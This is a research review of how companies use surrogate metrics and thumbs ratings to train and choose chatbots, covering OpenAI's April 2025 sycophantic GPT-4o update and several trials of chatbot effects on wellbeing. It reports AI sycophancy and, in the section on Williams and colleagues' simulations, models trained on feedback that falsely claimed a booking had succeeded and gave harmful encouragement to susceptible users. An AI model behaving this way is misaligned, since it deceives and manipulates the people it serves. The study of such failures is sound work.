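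Workshop participants generally preferred simple forecasts, partly because managers need to know why a number has moved. They also found it hard to predict a later outcome better than its own early value does. Researchers have also recently tried to make imperfect forecasts safer to use. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a method for recommending items with little history. The method uses early signals as imperfect evidence of a delayed reward rather than as a replacement for it.

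### Google's surrogates for return visits

Google has also used surrogates to train a recommender. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) wanted the system to make people return more often over several months. Training a system directly on this outcome is hard because a single recommendation has very little effect on whether someone returns months later.

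The researchers searched the logs of a platform with billions of users for early behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over five months. They compared people who had visited equally often at the start, to avoid just identifying the habits of heavy users. They then rewarded the recommender for producing this behaviour. They report that this improved long-term user experience in several live experiments.

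Xu and colleagues mean that people came back more often. They acknowledge that returning is only one aspect of a good experience, and some of the extra visits may be habit, as with time spent on social media. Comparing people who initially visited equally often also doesn't remove every hidden difference. For example, someone about to have more free time may explore the platform more now and visit more often later.

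### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

A change can raise a surrogate while making the true outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a company uses people's mood after a session with its chatbot to forecast their life satisfaction a year later. In its older records, people whose mood after sessions is 1 SD higher go on to have life satisfaction 0.3 SD higher. A more flattering version of the chatbot raises mood after sessions by 0.2 SD, so the company forecasts a gain in life satisfaction of 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 SD.

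But the new version also leads people to see their friends less, which lowers life satisfaction by 0.10 SD. The true overall effect is a loss of 0.04 SD. The forecast didn't capture this loss because surrogacy failed, as the harm didn't come from changes in mood after sessions.

Hidden common causes can make the error larger. Cheerful people tend to give high ratings both after sessions and when asked about their lives, even if the sessions make no difference. Suppose only a third of the relationship between these ratings in the older records is causal. The better mood then adds 0.02 SD to life satisfaction, and the true effect is a loss of 0.08 SD, while the index shows a gain of 0.06. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the same problem can make short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls.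 *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers another way to estimate late effects despite hidden common causes.

Comparability can also fail. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that runs informative advertisements and finds that people who click on them are more likely to buy. If the company then switches to clickbait, it will get more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would help, because people who clicked by mistake tend to leave quickly. In the chatbot example, the company could add users' contact with friends as a surrogate.

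This protection weakens once a company starts optimising the surrogates. One workshop participant described a team that sees that use after seven days predicts use after 60 days, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use then rises because of the notifications, which weren't a cause of use in the data the team learned from.

### Using these methods for wellbeing

Google and Netflix built these methods to forecast revenue and retention, not wellbeing. The statistics would work for any outcome, but someone has to measure that outcome in at least some long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no other way to check whether an early signal works as a surrogate for the outcome. A company can't use years of data on clicks and cancelled subscriptions to learn which early signals predict a change in life satisfaction.

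The company would need to assign people at random to different versions of its product and ask about their wellbeing six or twelve months later. It should ask about life satisfaction and relationships, sample their mood at random moments, and test what they can do without the product. It would also have to keep contacting former users, and probably pay them to answer.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, such an experiment would need final answers from about 6,300 people in each group. If people's answers at the start and end correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's starting answers reduces this to about 3,200. That is a small number for a large platform, but the company would need these people to answer a survey a year later, which most online experiments don't require.

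With several such experiments, the company could test possible surrogates. It could start with the same wellbeing questions after four weeks, since Netflix and others have found it hard to improve on early values of the outcome. It might then add sleep, contact with friends or performance on unaided tasks. It would need at least five long experiments, and in practice many more, to learn the weights of five surrogates from experiments alone.

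Google's post-period would be easier to adapt. A company could give two groups different versions of a chatbot for six months, then have both do the same work without it for a few weeks. If the trainee's group made more errors when reconciling accounts, their version had probably eroded their skills more, even if it had helped them a lot while they were using it. The company could also measure mood in those weeks, but it would need to keep measuring long enough to tell a lasting effect from a few days of missing the chatbot.

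## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on user approval

A chatbot company can find out whether people like a reply long before it knows whether the reply helped them. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating replies, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. The company later published two accounts of what went wrong.

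### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. It first trains a model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on both the signals and their relative weights.

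OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

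### Good test results and uneasy staff

OpenAI first tested the update offline, on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of people. In these tests, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version.

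*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

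Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each new model before release, which the company calls a vibe check. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, managers overrode a specific warning about sycophancy.

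OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable figures against the opinions of a few colleagues. They released the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI says that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

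By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked the update. Most people may have enjoyed it as much as the testers did. But OpenAI's own standards for the model's behavior explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company could judge the update by those standards as well as by its popularity.

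In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the shift larger. OpenAI also said that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Employees told the newspaper that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

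Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version restored by the rollback, was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH, the withdrawn update, was available for less than a week, so it can't explain crises that developed over months. The cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

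### How ratings come to favour agreement

Most replies never receive a rating, so developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people would approve of. They then train the chatbot on these predictions. Social networks similarly predict survey answers for posts that nobody has rated.

People usually rate a reply before they can know its effects. Suppose the trainee accountant asks whether she should wait for her sister to apologise first. The chatbot could tell her that she has every right to wait, or it could point out that she also said something hurtful and suggest phoning. She can tell immediately which reply is more pleasant, but she may need a month to find out which was better for the relationship, and by then she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. The chatbot also has only her side of the quarrel, so a reply that agrees with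 her will usually seem reasonable.

Training on user approval can turn users' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in a chatbot to agree. Suppose a chatbot gives frank and agreeable replies equally often, and users approve of 50 per cent of the frank ones and 55 per cent of the agreeable ones. The company keeps only the approved replies, trains the chatbot to reproduce them in the same proportions, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the ratio of agreeable to frank replies by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. After 10 rounds, 72 per cent of replies are agreeable, and after 30 rounds about 95 per cent are.

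Over the same 30 rounds, the overall approval rate rises only from 52.5 to 54.7 per cent. The company would see slightly better ratings, while frank replies would have almost disappeared.

In real training, other reward signals can favour frankness and hide a growing problem until it suddenly appears. Suppose the frank reply to the trainee's question scores 0.10 points higher than the agreeable one on the combined reward. Engineers propose three changes, each of which cuts this lead by 0.04. Tested alone, each change leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.06, so training still favours it. With all three, the agreeable reply is ahead by 0.02, and training favours the agreeable reply instead. This could explain why OpenAI's changes each looked harmless but together produced a sycophantic model.

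### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Companies also choose between finished versions, as OpenAI did when it picked HH. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest approval score. If the scores are normally distributed, the released version will score, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here measures the spread between versions, not between people.

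If a version's approval score has a correlation of 0.3 with how much it benefits users, the expected gain is:

0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 SD

So even a weak proxy can be useful when there are many versions to choose from. But there is still about a one in five chance that the winner benefits users less than the average version. The gain may also be small. If the SD of the versions' effects is only 0.02 of the SD of wellbeing between people, the winner raises users' wellbeing by 0.015 SD on average.

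This calculation assumes that the correlation stays at 0.3 among the highest-scoring versions. It can break down if some of what raises the score also does harm. Suppose that people approve equally of usefulness and flattery, but that flattery harms them:

score = usefulness + flattery

benefit = usefulness − 0.5 × flattery

Usefulness and flattery vary independently between versions, and usefulness has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the average result when the company releases the highest-scoring of 100 versions. All figures are in points relative to the average version.

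| SD of flattery | Winner's usefulness | Winner's flattery | Winner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.77 | +1.77 | +0.89 |
| 2 | +1.12 | +4.49 | −1.12 |

When flattery varies no more than usefulness, the score's correlation with benefit to users is about 0.3, and the highest-scoring version is better for users than the average version. When flattery varies twice as much as usefulness, the correlation is about −0.3. The highest-scoring version is still more useful than average, but it is so much more flattering that users end up worse off.

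The company could easily miss this change. If its earlier chatbots all showed similar restraint in flattering users, it would find that approval correlated with benefit. It might then train on approval, produce new versions that differ much more in how much they flatter, and keep relying on the old correlation. Testing more versions would make the result worse, with the expected loss growing from 1.12 points for 100 versions to 1.45 points for 1,000.

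OpenAI A/B tested only a handful of versions, so choosing among them was a weaker form of selection than the reinforcement learning that came before. The best of five versions typically scores about 1.2 standard deviations above average, whereas reinforcement learning had selected among a great many replies, partly by predicted or actual approval. OpenAI also used the same kind of rating to train the update and to judge it, as Meta did in its Reels test, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal a fault in the ratings.

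### Whether people approve of advice that harms them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about disputes with other people. They found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than humans did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

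The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. But they rated the quality of its replies higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would have picked the sycophantic one.

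The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

Changing the tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by making its chatbot less gushing. A dry reply telling the trainee she did nothing wrong could keep her from phoning her sister as effectively as a warm one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

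The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The comparison chatbot disapproved of people's actions, so it may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live experiment, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation, but did not follow their relationships or wellbeing over the next few weeks, as some trials of chatbots have.

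### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for similar conflicts in real use of Anthropic's Claude. They defined a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion of being under surveillance, or write every message in a user's romantic life.

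The researchers had Claude rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

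To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average. A thumbs-down can therefore help a company detect harm that users notice in time, but it is much less useful when the harm is a false belief, because users don't realize the belief is false.

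These data can't show that people would have preferred the disempowering reply to a better one, because users rated only the conversations they had. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may also give higher ratings in general. But the same pattern appeared across different subjects, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships higher than those about software.

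Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit such replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

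The result is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, so training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more disempowering. But the preference model didn't correct the problem either, because it showed almost no preference between replies that left decisions to the user and replies that took them over. The test was also imprecise, because the model that classified the replies sometimes put replies with no apparent difference into different categories.

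### When only a few users are susceptible

Average ratings can be good even if a chatbot treats a small group of users badly. Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations how this could happen. The researchers had other language models play the users and rate replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained Llama on the ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

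In one simulation, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. In another simulation, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage these users.

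The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback, while a small minority, described as gullible or dependent on the therapist, still rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was just 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

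The simulations show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies and put clear clues in the text that identified these users. Real users are harder to tell apart, and companies now train much larger models with many other reward signals. OpenAI's accounts of the April update describe a model that was too agreeable in general and do not mention it targeting susceptible users.

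But a company would struggle to detect targeting of this kind in an ordinary randomised test. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 2 per cent of its users by 0.5 SD and has no effect on the others. Average wellbeing falls by only 0.01 SD, and the test would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. If the company could identify the susceptible users beforehand and test them separately, it would need only about 63 in each group.

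### What OpenAI says it changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. This makes sycophancy a guardrail metric. The company also said it would give more weight to the opinions of staff who had tried the model, though it continued to treat user feedback as an important source of information.

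In April, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which OpenAI published in August, says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. According to the statement, OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT would also start to suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI was preparing changes to how it handled major personal decisions. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the question through instead of giving an answer.

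The statement does not explain how OpenAI tells whether someone has done what they came for, or how much this counts in training. If a user asked for help with a spreadsheet, the company could look for signs that the formula worked. To learn whether it had helped the trainee with her quarrel with her sister, it would probably have to ask her later. A 2026 proposal aims to train an assistant on such delayed answers so that it optimises for long-term wellbeing.

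In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It describes unhealthy reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users that the newspaper reported that year.

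OpenAI updated GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, and tested the new version in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The company reported, based on automated grading, that 97 per cent of the new version's replies met its standards, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. It also estimated that replies falling short of these standards had become about 80 per cent less common in real use.

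Mental health clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in 507 difficult conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they use different baseline models. But OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track its progress, so the automated score may partly measure how well the model had learned those definitions. The clinicians provide a more independent check, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on the company's mental health tests.

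All of these figures describe ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether people became less dependent on the chatbot or spent more time with friends. The drop in sycophantic replies that Anthropic found among its panel of Claude users during 2026 has the same limitation.

### Return visits as a sign of value

OpenAI continued to use return visits to judge ChatGPT. In the August statement, it says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. It adds that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term, so its goals align with theirs.

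There is a reasonable case for measuring return visits. People usually rate a reply within seconds, but they decide whether to return after they have had time to see the results of the conversation. If the chatbot puts errors in the trainee's reports and her manager complains, she may stop using it for reports, even if she gave every draft a thumbs-up. Return visits also cover everyone, including the many people who never rate anything. And OpenAI can count visits without rewarding long ones, which is useful because someone who gets a quick answer every morning may benefit more than someone who talks all evening once a month.

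But in April 2025 the return rate agreed with the thumbs ratings. Users returned more often with HH, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Return visits would have corrected the error only if the harm from flattery had become obvious to users during the test. People can also return out of habit, as the experiments that paid people to use social media less suggest. And some people stop using a chatbot because it has solved their problem. The trainee, for example, may stop using ChatGPT every day if she makes up with her sister and starts phoning her in the evenings again.

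A target for return visits can also pressure a company to undo its own safety improvements. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competition yet. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also said it would make ChatGPT friendlier for people who wanted this, and customers can now choose its personality.

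Giving people this choice respects their wishes and may do most of them no harm. But return visits, like time spent on social media, can't show whether people benefit. OpenAI would learn more by separating visits for practical tasks from visits for emotional support, and by asking a random sample of users from each group a few weeks later whether the conversations had helped. A sharp fall in return visits would still warn that something had broken, but a rise would count as an improvement only if the later answers improved too.

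## Trials of chatbots over several weeks

Researchers can test whether an appealing chatbot has lasting benefits by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, letting them talk for several weeks, and then asking them about their lives rather than the chatbot's replies. Several teams have done this since 2025, with general-purpose models, companion chatbots and wellbeing apps. The largest trials mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they can show which kind is better for people but are much weaker evidence on whether people would be better off without one.

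### Four weeks of text or voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran alongside OpenAI's log study. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups. People talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

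The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports that people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were about 0.05 standard deviations or less.

Random assignment doesn't fully rule out bias in these comparisons, because the analysis compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the voices made people use it for longer (5.6 minutes a day with the professional voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, against 4.4 with text). Suppose people use the chatbot more when they are having a bad month. With text, only someone having a very bad month might reach ten minutes a day, while the expressive voice might keep someone having an ordinary month talking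 that long. Among people who used the chatbot for ten minutes a day, the voice group would then be less lonely even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

The trial's better-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier answers. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Long conversations may isolate people, or people who become lonely during the month, for example after falling out with a friend, may talk to the chatbot more. In Anthropic's panel of Claude users, the amount of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing.

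Across all nine groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who are lonelier than usual when they join a study also tend to be less lonely a month later, with or without a chatbot.

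### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and past experiences, and shows an interest in the user's life, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and distant.

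The researchers could have written these styles into the chatbot's instructions, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. They changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing the next word. From about 16,000 pairs of friendly and distant replies, the researchers learned one further list of numbers, a steering vector, and added it to the model's own numbers at one layer:

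new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes friendly replies more likely, a negative λ makes distant ones more likely, and values further from zero have a stronger effect. The trial used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with five values of λ from −1 to +1. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, while models that relied on written instructions changed a great deal.

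The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their own emotional lives or British policy, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91 per cent of those who started the conversations reached the final session.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking chatbots and risen for the others. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. They most liked moderately friendly chatbots, with λ around 0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their model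 at λ = 0.28.

As a measure of attachment, people rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots and rose over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined. People who had used relationship-seeking chatbots also ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

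The evidence that people came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they came to like it less. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether, and the difference in growth between friendly and distant chatbots was only just significant. Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by their individual trends and found that 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who use it, but this figure depends on only four weekly sadness ratings per person.

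After four weeks, people with friendly chatbots and people with distant ones had similar emotional and social health. The researchers scored each by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 SD, which could have been due to chance. An effect on emotional health as large as the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely. The friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this gain shrank over the month.

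People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated policy. To see whether talking about feelings had done harm or only missed a benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had a single conversation and then none for a month. The policy group had better emotional health than these people, and the emotional group had about the same. This suggests that daily talk about feelings did no harm but took the place of something more useful. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so those in one may have differed from those in the other in other ways.

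The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery. Memory had little effect on enjoyment and none on emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The study similarly found that changes in how close people felt to the model came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

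### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau and colleagues tested a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and contacted people again two to three weeks later, when about 95 per cent replied. Their comparison group was more informative than most because it talked to the same model, but about hobbies and interests. The other eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and differed in whether the chatbot had safety instructions, aimed to give practical advice, and had information about the person.

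Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a wellbeing measure that combined ten questionnaires. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04, so the advice probably brought little or no lasting gain over a chat about hobbies. The hobby conversation temporarily cheered people up, and thinking about a problem for 20 minutes is less enjoyable than talking about a hobby, so the early difference doesn't mean that the advice made people miserable.

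Those who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than those who had not. However, people in the hobby group who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved at least as much, so the difference is not good evidence that the advice itself helped. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and start to feel better, whatever the advice is.

People whose chatbot had access to personal information scored slightly higher at the follow-up, by 0.05 points, than those whose chatbot did not, but still no higher than the hobby group. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each condition developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions. The researchers had screened out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09 per cent of the total, so an ordinary chatbot could carry more risk. Because everyone talked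 to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

### Three weeks of flattery

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after a sycophantic conversation. In the largest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans in four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot.

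The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm. Because models tend to approve of users even without instructions to do so, the researchers used a second pass to remove any approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the neutral one. They also found it more helpful and felt that it understood them better. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

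But people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD lower). They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised people's standards, so a friend who interrupts, forgets or disagrees may seem worse next to a chatbot that never does. One of their shorter studies supports this. After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that it would take more effort (by 0.18 SD) to make someone close to them understand the same problem.

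The satisfaction result needs confirmation because the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly satisfaction ratings can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and people's view of themselves. The three chatbot styles also did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt in general.

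Giving users a choice would probably not avoid the problem. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three styles, unlabelled, and 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that its advice was the most useful.

### Companions and wellbeing apps

General-purpose models aren't designed to relieve loneliness, so a chatbot built for the purpose might do better. Early results were encouraging. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier just after discussing a topic with a chatbot than after writing about it in a journal. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people used a companion chatbot daily for a week. They were less lonely after each session than before it, and their loneliness declined gradually over the week. However, the paper acknowledges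 that the study's daily check-ins may themselves have felt supportive. The relief from each session shrank during the week.

Longer trials with a comparison activity have been less favourable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) appears to summarise the same trial, which it says involved 183 people and used word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. It didn't seem especially addictive either, since the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial.

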